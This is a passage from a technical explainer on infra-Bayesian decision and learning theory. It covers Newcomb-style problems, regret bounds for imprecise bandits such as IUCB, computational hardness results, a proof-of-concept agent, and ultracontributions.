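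| Third-person | one belief about the whole history of the world, including the agent's policy or actions | a belief about the starting state and, for each state, a belief about the next state |

A belief function is the static first-person form. To convert it to the static third-person form, the agent adds complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. The result is a belief D about pairs of a policy and a history. For any function f of such pairs,

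E_D[f] = min over π of E_Θ(π)[f(π, ·)].

To go back, the agent updates D on the statement "my policy is π". Like any infra-Bayesian update, this requires a utility for the cases it rules out. After an observation, the agent uses its real utility for those cases. But when it decides on a policy, it has no reason to care what would have happened under a different one, because those cases have become contradictions.

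The theory already assigns a value to contradictions. Each new constraint on a belief removes members from the set, which can only raise the minimum. A contradictory belief has the highest value of all, which is 1 if utilities are limited to the range from 0 to 1 and infinite otherwise, since the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. The conversion is therefore

E_Θ(π)[U] = E_D[U if the policy is π, and 1 otherwise].

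This undoes the first formula, because E_Θ(π)[U] is never more than 1. In Newcomb's problem, suppose $2,000,000 has a utility of 1. D contains two certain outcomes, "one-box and get $1,000,000" and "two-box and get $1,000", along with their mixtures. If the agent updates on one-boxing, the two certain outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1, respectively, so the lowest value is 0.5. If it updates on two-boxing, they are worth 1 and 0.0005, so the lowest value is 0.0005. Assigning a value of 1 has the same effect as Nirvana but doesn't require a fictitious outcome.

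To convert a dynamic belief to a static one, it is enough to run its rule forward forever. In the other direction, Appel treats the complete history as a hidden destiny fixed at the start, and each step of the dynamic form reveals a little more of it. If the agent's action agrees with the destiny, the next observation follows; otherwise the result is a contradiction, with a value of 1. In this picture, the agent influences the world by making bad destinies impossible.

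Whether a belief function is causal, pseudocausal or acausal depends on what the states of the world record. States that record both a policy and a destiny, as in D, can represent any belief function. States that record only the destiny can represent exactly the pseudocausal ones, because Omega's prediction can then differ from the agent's real policy. Causal belief functions correspond to states that specify a response to every possible sequence of actions. In each case, every way of converting a belief from one form to another gives the same result.

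This answers the complaint that the reward is arbitrary, but not the other half of the objection. Whoever writes down Θ still has to build in Omega's accuracy, and the mathematics only expresses that assumption in another form.

### The cosmic ray problem

In evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by the expected utility conditional on taking it. This can lead to a bad choice when the agent is already nearly sure of what it will do. Suppose going right is worth 0.5 and going left 0.4. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits the agent and flips its action, and the damage makes the outcome worth 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left. If it went right, a cosmic ray would almost certainly be the reason, so the expected utility conditional on going right is close to 0. The agent therefore goes left, which confirms its belief.

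An infra-Bayesian agent that updates on its own action, and assigns a value of 1 to the cases this rules out, can hold any of three beliefs about this problem.

| Belief | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| A single distribution: 0.999 on left without a ray, 0.001 on right because of a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Either left without a ray for certain, or right because of a ray for certain | 0.4 | 0 |
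| Either choice, with a 0.001 chance that a ray flips it | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

With the single distribution, the agent goes right because the 0.999 probability on left counts as a contradiction worth 1. This choice is correct but doesn't depend on the 0.5, and the agent would still go right if going right without a ray were worth only 0.3. An agent that reasoned this way might also do something disastrous just because it was confident that it wouldn't.

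Appel concludes that the agent's belief should contain, for each action, at least one distribution under which that action is likely, rather than assign a single probability to the agent's own action. In the bottom row of the table, the agent has a free choice and rays are rare. It goes right because right is worth 0.5 and left is worth 0.4, and it would go left if right were worth only 0.3. In the middle row, going right actually causes the ray, so the agent is correct to go left.

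The paradox of the perfect self-model is another reason for this Knightian uncertainty. The agent can defy any prediction of its own action, so Appel compares the agent to an adversary that uses more computation than the prediction took.

A prior over several hypotheses also offers some protection. Suppose a contradiction is worth 1. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 makes an action all but impossible, while hypotheses with the other 0.9 allow it and give it a worst case of 0. The action is then worth only about 0.1. If a contradiction were worth infinity, a single hypothesis that ruled the action out could outweigh all the rest.

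The proposal removes the self-confirming belief, but the agent still needs a correct description of the problem to choose correctly. The two beliefs that contain several distributions lead to opposite actions because they describe different worlds.

### Comparison with updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory tells an agent to choose the policy that looked best before it made any observations, taking into account everything in the world that depends on the policy. Appel and Kosoy proved that their theory agrees with it. Let S be a set of environments that may respond to the agent's whole policy, provided that very late changes to the policy have little effect on the present and that one limit on this effect holds for the whole set. There is then an acausal belief function Θ such that

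argmax over π of min over e in S of E_π·e[U] = argmax over π of E_Θ(π)[U].

If S has only one member, the left side is the policy that updateless decision theory recommends. If S has several, the agent applies maximin to them, again before any observation.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked how this approach differs from evidential decision theory that assigns probability zero to worlds where Omega is wrong. The two theories recommend the same action in Newcomb's problem, but their recommendations differ when the agent learns something before it acts.

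In XOR blackmail, there is a 1% chance that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent may send a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either there are termites or the agent will pay, but not both. An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when there are termites, and its expected loss is $10,000. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that the house has no termites.

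In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950, and refusing is worth 0. The infra-Bayesian agent still prefers to pay after seeing heads, because its update includes the value of the branch that did not occur. Before normalising, the continuation "pay" has a constant of 5,000 from tails and loses 50 from heads, while "refuse" has a constant of 0 because Omega pays nothing on tails to an agent that would refuse on heads.

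| Problem | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Updateless and infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |

An agent that follows causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. It therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because their contents are already fixed when it chooses.

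In the transparent problem with a perfect Omega, the agent agrees with updateless decision theory only if it uses an acausal belief function. Appel and Kosoy also had no treatment of the absent-minded driver problem, in which an agent cannot remember whether it has already passed a junction, because their agents always know their own history. They acknowledge that the comparison is "cheating, in a sense", since the agent starts with the correct belief function. Without it, an agent would have to learn from experience that Omega's predictions come true.

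## Can an infra-Bayesian agent learn, and has one been built?

An agent that starts without the right belief function has to learn from experience. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, for example, it could take one box on some days and both on others, and compare the results. Learning theorists measure how much an agent loses by having to learn as regret, the gap between what it earns and what it could have earned by knowing the truth from the start. For an infra-Bayesian agent, the truth is a set of distributions, so regret needs a new definition.

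### Regret against a set

Suppose the agent acts for T rounds. In each round it picks an action a, sees an outcome o and receives the reward r(a, o), where r is a function it knows. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action. The environment may use any distribution in that set, and may change it from round to round in response to everything that has happened so far. The value that M guarantees for an action, and the best guaranteed value, are

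v_M(a) = min over P in M(a) of E_P[r(a, o)] and V_M = max over a of v_M(a).

The agent's regret under M is

T · V_M − min over environments consistent with M of E[total reward].

Learning theorists call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, and call the actions arms. For example, two slot machines, A and B, each return a red, black or yellow ball. Red pays 1, black pays 1/2 and yellow pays nothing. Under the true hypothesis, the chance of red is 0.6 on A and 0.5 on B, and the chances of black and yellow are not specified. Murphy can make every ball that isn't red yellow, so the guaranteed values are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. An agent that always plays A has no regret.

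The usual measure for adversarial problems compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. Suppose the balls that aren't red are always yellow on machine A and black on machine B. A then pays 0.6 a round and B would have paid 0.75, so an agent that always plays A has a hindsight regret of 0.15 a round. This comparison assumes that B would still have paid 0.75 if the agent had played it. The hypothesis doesn't support that assumption, because it allows B to return yellow balls whenever the agent plays it.

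Low hindsight regret implies low regret under the true hypothesis, because the arm with the best guaranteed value would have earned at least V_M in every round. With few arms, an agent can achieve both, but in larger problems low hindsight regret may be impossible. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of multi-step problems in which hindsight regret grows exponentially with the number of steps, whatever the algorithm.

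An agent with this weaker goal can still do well when its environment is favourable. Several hypotheses can be true of one environment, and an agent with low regret under all of them earns, on average, about as much as the most favourable one guarantees. If B returns only red and black balls, and this is one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent must eventually earn close to 0.75 a round.

Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds stays below a constant times T^p, for some p < 1, under every hypothesis in the class. The average regret per round then shrinks to 0 as T grows.

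Irreversible mistakes can make this impossible. Suppose the agent must go through one of two doors in the first round and can never come back. Under one hypothesis, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the right door leads to a reward of 0. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. However the agent chooses, even at random, it has at least a 1/2 chance of picking the wrong door under one of the hypotheses, so its expected regret there is about T/2 or more. Using sets of distributions does not help. The agent could avoid regret by merging the two hypotheses into one that allows either arrangement, but only because the merged hypothesis guarantees so little. Bandits avoid this problem because every arm is available again in the next round.

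### The IUCB algorithm

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis, gives a learning algorithm for bandits of this kind. One of its examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead out of a residential district, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema are unknown constants. How residents divide their trips between the two may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. A hypothesis therefore specifies the two constants but not how the trips are divided.

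Older methods don't cover this case. Stochastic bandit theory assumes that each arm has a fixed average reward. Adversarial bandit theory drops that assumption, but with infinitely many arms it requires the reward to vary with the arm in a regular way. That condition could fail here, because drivers might change their habits abruptly when a light passes a certain length. Kosoy requires only that the set of possible outcome distributions depends on the arm in a regular way.

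In her setting, outcomes are vectors, and each hypothesis limits the expected outcome of an arm by a system of linear equations. The coefficients of these equations depend linearly on an unknown vector θ with D dimensions, so learning the hypothesis means learning θ. The algorithm, imprecise UCB or IUCB, extends a standard method called upper confidence bound. It works in cycles:

1. Start with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis.
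2. Find the hypothesis in the set with the highest best guaranteed value, and play the arm that is best under it.
3. Keep playing this arm and track the average outcome. After τ rounds of the cycle, measure how far each hypothesis in the set is from fitting this average. Stop when the largest misfit reaches 2(D + 1)η/√τ, where η is a margin chosen in advance.
4. Remove every hypothesis whose misfit exceeds η/√τ, and return to step 2.

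With the two slot machines, the agent might begin with the hypothesis that A always returns red. It plays A, finds that about 60% of the balls are red, and rules out every hypothesis in which A's chance of red is far from 0.6. The most optimistic remaining hypothesis may be that B always returns red, so the agent tries B. It never rules out a hypothesis based on the proportions of black and yellow balls, because no hypothesis in this class specifies them.

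The optimism in step 2 limits the regret. As long as the true hypothesis is in the confidence set, the chosen hypothesis guarantees at least as much as the true one. If the average outcome fits the chosen hypothesis, the agent earns about what that hypothesis guarantees, so it has little regret even if the hypothesis is false. If the average doesn't fit, the cycle ends and the confidence set shrinks. Step 4 reduces the set's width in some direction by a factor of at least 2(D + 1), which cuts its volume by a constant fraction. The set therefore becomes thin in one direction after another, and only a limited number of cycles can add much regret.

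### How fast IUCB learns

The bound on IUCB's regret uses two geometric quantities, S and R. For S, picture the possible average outcomes as a solid body and a hypothesis's equations as a plane that cuts through it. For points p on the plane but outside the body, S is the smallest value of

(distance from p to the body) / (distance from p to the part of the plane inside the body),

over all arms and hypotheses. If S is close to 0, some plane barely grazes the body. An average outcome can then lie very close to the plane and still be far from every outcome the hypothesis allows. The data seem to fit, but the agent may earn much less than the hypothesis guarantees.

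R is the largest length of any hypothesis vector. Random noise moves the average outcome away from the true hypothesis's prediction, and R limits how much this can increase the misfit the algorithm measures. A larger R requires a wider margin η, so the algorithm removes false hypotheses more slowly.

Both quantities are moderate in many natural cases. If each hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, as it does for each slot machine, S is 1. If it fixes the probabilities of n logically independent events, S is at least 1/n. Kosoy also gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses each month. Studies have shown how symptom A depends on the doses, up to an unknown constant for each patient, and how symptom C depends on the doses and the other two symptoms. Nobody can predict symptom B. For this problem, S is 1 and R is at most 12.

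With W for the number of independent equations in a hypothesis, the main theorem says that IUCB's regret is at most

Õ(R · (1/S) · D² · W^(5/6) · √T),

plus a term that grows at most logarithmically with T. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, roughly √W can replace W^(5/6). The number of arms doesn't appear, so the bound also covers infinitely many arms.

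Regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to log T, if the hypotheses are well separated. This means that whenever an optimistic false hypothesis would lead the agent to a worse arm, the average outcomes it allows for that arm are at least a fixed distance from those the true hypothesis allows. Some repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs meet this condition, whereas earlier bounds for such games grew as √T.

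Kosoy's regret bound for IUCB is not the best possible in every case. Her setting includes stochastic linear bandits, where each arm's expected reward is a fixed linear function of θ, and her theorem gives them a regret bound of about D²√T. Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already achieved D√T up to logarithmic factors and proved that no algorithm can do better. With 10 dimensions, the IUCB bound is therefore about 10 times larger than the best achievable regret.

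Kosoy also proved that the bound must depend on both S and R. If regret grows as f(1/S) · √T, then f must grow faster than every power of 1/S with exponent below 1/2. If it grows as g(R) · √T, then g must grow at least as fast as R^(1/3).

The example behind the result on S also explains why she uses equations and not inequalities. As S approaches 0, the hypotheses turn into inequalities, each allowing the part of an n-dimensional ball on one side of a flat cut. Regret is then at least about T^((n−3)/(n−1)), which is T^0.5 for n = 5 and T^0.9 for n = 21, so no exponent below 1 works for every n. This is one reason her early work on learning favoured affine infradistributions, whose credal sets are defined by equations.

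### A general theory of regret

IUCB relies on the linear structure of its hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy looked for a measure of how hard any class of hypotheses is to learn, and adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced in 2021 for hypotheses that are single distributions.

The original coefficient starts from the agent's current estimate of the environment. A good way of choosing actions should either earn a high reward or produce evidence that the estimate is wrong. So the agent considers the hypotheses that its actions would hardly distinguish from the estimate, and chooses its actions to minimize the largest regret among them. The coefficient is that minimum.

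With credal sets, "hardly distinguish" needs a new meaning. Suppose the estimate for slot machine A is 60% red and 40% black, and a hypothesis says 60% red with the other colours open. The hypothesis allows the estimated distribution, so no amount of data from it could count against the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a one-sided distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ,

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over P in Ψ of min over Q in Φ of D_H(P, Q),

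which is 0 whenever Φ contains Ψ. Here D_H is the Hellinger distance, given by D_H(P, Q)² = ½ Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))². Their version of the coefficient, for an estimate N and a class of hypotheses 𝓗, is

dec_ε(𝓗, N) = min over p, max over μ, of E[V_M − v_N(a)], subject to E[D(N(a) → M(a))²] ≤ ε².

The agent draws the action a from the distribution p. The weights μ on the hypotheses M add up to at most 1. They create a gradual cutoff, so that a hypothesis whose squared distance is twice the limit can still count with weight 1/2. Writing dec_ε(𝓗) for the largest value over all estimates N, the main theorem gives

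regret ≤ 2T · dec_ε(𝓗) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

The algorithm behind this bound, called Estimations to Decisions, draws each action from the distribution p that solves the minimisation for the current estimate. With probability 1 − δ, β bounds the total squared distance between the estimates and the true hypothesis, and α bounds the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward. Accurate estimates can't overstate the reward for long when hypotheses are single distributions, but they can when hypotheses are sets of distributions. For example, if the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is always 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits the hypothesis perfectly but is too high.

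Appel and Kosoy built an estimator that controls both errors by imitating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an account that bets against the current estimate when the two disagree. Another account bets that the reward will be lower than estimated. The algorithm sets the estimates so that the total wealth of all accounts stays constant whatever happens. An account that kept making a profit would eventually hold more than this total, which is impossible, so neither kind of error can persist. For a class of 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, β is ln(2 × 1,000/0.01), or about 12.2, however many rounds the agent plays.

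When the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, the coefficient determines which classes are learnable. A class is learnable if its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and no algorithm can learn it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power. The exact rate of learning is less certain. When the coefficient shrinks as √ε, for instance, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as T^(1/2).

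For linear bandits, the theory improves Kosoy's dependence on D from D² to D, matching the classical result.

| Quantity | Regret bound for IUCB, 2024 | Improved bound, 2025 | Least possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension D | D² | D | D |
| 1/S | 1/S | 1/S | nearly (1/S)^(1/2) |
| R | R | R | R^(1/3) |
| Equations W | W^(5/6), or about √W for finitely many outcomes | √W | unknown |

### From single choices to sequences

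The same theory covers multi-step decisions if the agent treats a whole episode as one round. The action is then a policy, and the outcome is everything that happens in the episode. A hypothesis that assigns each policy a credal set over histories is a belief function in the earlier sense, so the general theorem allows worlds that depend on the agent's policy.

Appel and Kosoy's own application, the robust Markov decision process, is more conventional. The environment has n states, the agent has k actions, and a credal set describes the reward and next state for each state and action. For T episodes of ℓ steps, they obtain a regret bound of Õ(ℓ√(n³kT)). The best earlier bound was Õ(ℓ²(nkT²)^(1/3)), where one factor of ℓ comes from a looser limit on rewards. Ignoring that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds n⁷k, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states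 and 4 actions.

Appel and Kosoy's proof relies on replacing each full hypothesis with a much weaker one that assigns a single recommended action to each state at each step. The weaker hypothesis is only that, if the agent takes this action, the expected reward plus a number attached to the next state is at least some constant. It is true whenever the original is true, and low regret under it implies low regret under the original. The agent therefore has little to learn, because it can ignore what the other actions would do.

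Every episode starts again from the same state, so the bound doesn't deal with mistakes that last beyond an episode.

### How much computation does learning take?

These regret bounds limit how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, but not how much computation each round takes. Estimations to Decisions has to solve an optimisation problem over the whole class of hypotheses in every round, which may take far too long. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) asks when a learner can keep both regret and computation low. "Robust bandits" is the newer name for imprecise bandits. The learner must run in time polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret must grow no faster than T raised to some power below 1.

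An efficient learner exists for linear bandits in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and S has a known lower bound. Its regret is Õ(√T), which no algorithm can improve by more than logarithmic factors.

For each arm x and its expected outcome m, the true hypothesis requires the combined vector (1, x, m) to lie in some unknown subspace. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that stays close to this subspace and grows as data arrive. It plays the arm with the highest score,

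min over y of [r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y)],

where p(x, y) measures how far the ellipsoid would have to stretch to reach (1, x, y), with values up to 1 inside it. The penalty λp makes the score optimistic, since it discounts bad outcomes that the data do not yet support. The learner keeps playing the same arm until n · p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where ȳ is the average of the n outcomes so far, and then enlarges the ellipsoid to take in the new direction. This happens only about log T times. With λ = √T, the total regret is about √T.

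Finding the best arm means maximising a minimum, which is often hard. For balls, Kosoy and Pathak convert the minimum into a maximum and apply an existing polynomial-time method. They report that they proved an earlier bound of T^(2/3) mostly by themselves and that the language model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient learner would also give efficient solutions to many problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

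| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | linear | yes |
| simplex | ball | linear | yes |
| ball | simplex | linear | NP-hard |
| general polytope | ball | linear | NP-hard |
| ball | ball | products of arm, outcome and hypothesis | NP-hard |

The third row is the most troubling for the theory, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions). When there are finitely many arms, however, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits are efficient, and their regret grows with the square root of the number of arms. The second row reduces to this case because the learner only needs the corners of the simplex.

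In the hard cases in the table, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy for such an agent but learning is still hard. Good planning methods alone will therefore not make every class of hypotheses practical to learn.

Kosoy and Pathak point to related work on prediction by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, and by Kosoy. In this work, each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels for every case, and the learner has to name any one of them.

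### The first software agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 workshop paper, presents what its authors call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. The program stores a belief as a finite list of a-measures, the corners of the set of minimal points, and updates only these. It builds beliefs from single environments by taking weighted mixtures and unions in any combination.

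In each round, the agent evaluates a finite list of policies, some of them random. For each policy, it computes the lowest value that any stored a-measure gives. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest and draws an action from that policy. It then updates the a-measures on what it observes and normalises the set.

As a check, the agent was given a belief with a single a-measure and compared with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. Their choices and regret were identical, as the theory predicts.

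The next experiment used a bandit with Knightian uncertainty. The first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change every round in ways the agent couldn't predict. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. The comparison agents were Bayesians who were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm.

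The paper measures regret against the better arm in the actual environment. By that measure, the infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 a round, while a Bayesian agent that plays the first arm can lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This advantage depends on the Bayesian agent's prior, and the paper acknowledges that with a uniform prior it would also play the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't learn anything in this experiment, because it has no regret against the guaranteed value of 0.4 from the first round on.

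In the version of Newcomb's problem used here, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability q, one-boxing earns 10q on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10q, so one-boxing is better when q is above 0.55. Across 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent consistently chose the better policy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule and not its ability to discover that a predictor is reliable. This experiment included no rival agents.

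A last experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, an agent that chooses the better-looking arm occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky. The table shows the results for agents that always take the action they currently value most.

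| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads it to play the worse arm. Each such play adds 0.4 to its regret, so its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 plays of that arm. The agent learned which arm gave a reward more often and then avoided it. This follows from treating "safe" and "risky" as a union. If they had been two separate laws with prior weights, the agent would have behaved like a Bayesian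 with the same weights.

None of these problems has a state that the agent's actions can change. One can therefore work out the right answers by hand, which makes the problems good tests of whether the program represents beliefs and computes worst cases correctly. But they leave out the situations Appel and Kosoy designed the update rule for, where an agent must carry out a plan over several steps without abandoning it halfway. They also do little to test non-realizability, since the agent's belief describes the environment correctly in the Knightian bandit and Newcomb's problem. The paper lists large hypothesis classes, continuous states and planning over several steps as future work.

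The learning theorems don't cover this agent either. IUCB plays the arm that looks best under its most optimistic remaining hypothesis, so it tries arms it knows little about. The software agent has no such incentive to explore, and its reported regret, measured against the best policy in the actual environment, still grows linearly.

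## What are ultracontributions, and what is an ultraprobability?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the part of the theory about which computations the world runs, scores outcomes by losses instead of utilities. The agent wants a low loss, so Murphy now picks the measure that maximizes the expected loss. A belief in this form, called an ultracontribution, is a set of measures with no constants attached, each with total mass at most 1. The switch doesn't affect any decision. Appel wrote most of the proofs about physicalism in the older form and converted them afterwards.

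### From utilities to losses

Take a utility function f with values between 0 and 1, and define the loss as l = 1 − f. An a-measure (λμ, b) then values f at

λ · E_μ[f] + b = (λ + b) − λ · E_μ[l].

In a cohomogenous infradistribution, every minimal point has λ + b = 1, so the right side is 1 − λ · E_μ[l]. The lowest expected utility is therefore 1 minus the highest value of λ · E_μ[l]. Since b is always 1 − λ, the agent needs to store only the measure λμ.

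For example, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of playing a game with an expected utility of 0.8, and gets a utility of 1 if the game doesn't take place. The a-measure is (0.5μ, 0.5), and its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9. In terms of losses, the game has an expected loss of 0.2, so the measure 0.5μ gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The missing half of the mass represents the case where there is no game and the agent loses nothing.

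If the agent got only 0.3 without the game, its loss in that case would be 0.7. The expected loss would then be 0.1 + 0.35, and the belief would need a constant again. The simpler form works only when the cases left out of the measure have no loss. Physicalism meets this condition because it leaves out cases that contradict the agent's policy, which have a utility of 1 and so a loss of 0.

### Contributions and ultracontributions

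Let X be a finite set of outcomes. A contribution θ gives each outcome x a mass θ(x) of at least 0, with a total of at most 1. Its value on a loss function l is θ(l) = Σ θ(x) · l(x). One contribution lies below another if it gives no outcome more mass than the other does.

An ultracontribution Θ is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed, convex and downward closed. Downward closed means that if the set contains a contribution, it also contains everything below it. Its value for a loss function is

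Θ(l) = max over θ in Θ of θ(l).

The first three conditions serve the same purposes as they do for infradistributions. Downward closure adds only contributions with less mass, which cannot yield a higher loss when losses are never negative. Like upper completion, it gives every belief a standard form without changing any value.

The standard form is unique. Suppose a contribution η lies outside Θ. Because Θ is closed and convex, some function l, which may be negative in places, satisfies η(l) > Θ(l). Replacing the negative values of l with 0 gives a loss function. This change cannot lower the value under η. It also cannot raise the value under Θ, because Murphy could already achieve the same result by taking a member of Θ and removing its mass wherever l was negative, and downward closure keeps what is left in Θ. The loss function therefore has a higher value under η than under Θ. So two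 different ultracontributions assign different values to at least one loss function.

With two outcomes, heads and tails, a contribution is a point (x, y) with x + y ≤ 1. The belief that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 is the rectangle of all points with x ≤ 0.6 and y ≤ 0.4. Its corner (0.6, 0.4) determines every value.

An ultradistribution is an ultracontribution that contains at least one full probability distribution, so a sure loss of 1 has value 1. The contradictory belief is the set {0}, which contains only the zero contribution. This contribution has no mass, so every loss function has value 0. Every ultracontribution contains the zero contribution, so the intersection of two ultracontributions is never empty.

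As with infradistributions, a functional can replace the set. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists the properties that the functional F(l) = Θ(l) must have:

- convex: F(pl + (1 − p)l′) ≤ p·F(l) + (1 − p)·F(l′), so hedging never raises the loss above the average;
- monotone: F never falls when l rises;
- homogeneous: F(al) = a·F(l) for every a ≥ 0.

Since no contribution has a mass above 1, F(1) is also at most 1. Conversely, each functional of this kind comes from exactly one ultracontribution, the set of all θ with θ(l) ≤ F(l) for every loss function l. The convexity of F corresponds to the concavity of infradistributions, and F is homogeneous because there are no constant terms.

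### Where the missing mass comes from

In the Ellsberg urn from earlier, the chances of red, black and yellow are 1/3, t and 2/3 − t, with t between 0 and 2/3. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, and its loss would have been zero if the ball had been yellow. The update removes the mass on yellow and adds no constant. Each distribution becomes a contribution with mass 1/3 on red and t on black, so its total mass is 2/3 − t short of 1.

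A bet on red loses 1 if the ball is black, so its highest expected loss is 2/3. A bet on black loses 1 if the ball is red, so its highest expected loss is 1/3, and the agent bets on black. These figures match the utilities of 1/3 and 2/3 that the infra-Bayesian update gave when yellow paid 1.

The contribution with t = 2/3 lies above all the others and has total mass 1. After downward closure, the updated belief is the same as the belief that the ball is red with probability 1/3 and black with probability 2/3. Urns with yellow balls can only lower the agent's expected loss, so they no longer affect its decisions, even though the agent hasn't ruled them out.

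Learning that the ball is not red, by contrast, leaves contributions with mass t on black and 2/3 − t on yellow. The largest total mass among them is 2/3, so the result is not an ultradistribution until every mass is divided by 2/3.

Removing the mass outside an event E gives the same result as intersecting the belief with ⊤_E, the set of all contributions whose mass lies entirely in E. Write χ_E for the function that is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, and χ_E θ for θ with its mass outside E removed. The claim is that

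{χ_E θ : θ in Θ} = Θ ∩ ⊤_E,

and the proof takes two lines:

1. If θ is in Θ, then χ_E θ lies below θ, so it is in Θ by downward closure, and all its mass is in E.
2. If θ is in Θ and all its mass is in E, then θ = χ_E θ, so θ is on the left side too.

It follows that (Θ ∩ ⊤_E)(l) = Θ(χ_E l). This identity fails for credal sets, where intersection keeps only the distributions that give the event probability 1. In the urn example, no distribution gives "not red" probability 1, so the intersection is empty. For ultracontributions, ruling out the cases outside E is the same operation as adding the assumption that E holds. Physicalism uses this operation to work out what would happen under each policy.

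### Ultraprobability

The ultraprobability of an event E is Θ(χ_E), the largest mass that any contribution in the belief assigns to E. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the term for the highest probability that the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows. The ultraprobability of E is also the agent's highest expected loss if it loses 1 when E happens and nothing otherwise.

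Before any evidence, black has an ultraprobability of 2/3 and "not black" has one of 1, which add up to 5/3. Murphy maximises each with a different urn. For any ultradistribution, the ultraprobabilities of an event E and its complement add up to at least 1, because the belief contains a full distribution P, and P(E) + P(not E) = 1.

A high ultraprobability therefore says little about whether an event will happen. The lower probability of E answers a different question, namely how much probability E is guaranteed to have. Taking the smallest mass over Θ would not work, since Θ contains the zero contribution and the answer would always be 0. Instead, consider a bet that pays 1 if E happens. It has a loss of 1 on the complement of E, so its lowest expected utility is

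lower probability of E = 1 − Θ(χ_not E).

When Θ comes from a credal set, this is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives to E, because P(E) = 1 − P(not E) for each of them.

| Event in the urn | Ultraprobability | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 2/3 | 0 |
| yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| not red | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| not black | 1 | 1/3 |
| not yellow | 1 | 1/3 |

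For a general contribution θ, 1 − θ(not E) equals θ(E) plus the missing mass. The formula for lower probability thus counts missing mass as if E had happened, which is misleading unless Θ is an ultradistribution. For example, after the agent learns "not red", the formula gives black a lower probability of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. This 1/3 is entirely the mass missing from red, since the urn may hold no black balls. Dividing the contributions by 2/3 first gives black an ultraprobability of 1 and a lower probability of 0. Under the contradictory belief {0}, the formula gives every event a lower probability of 1, although its ultraprobability is 0.

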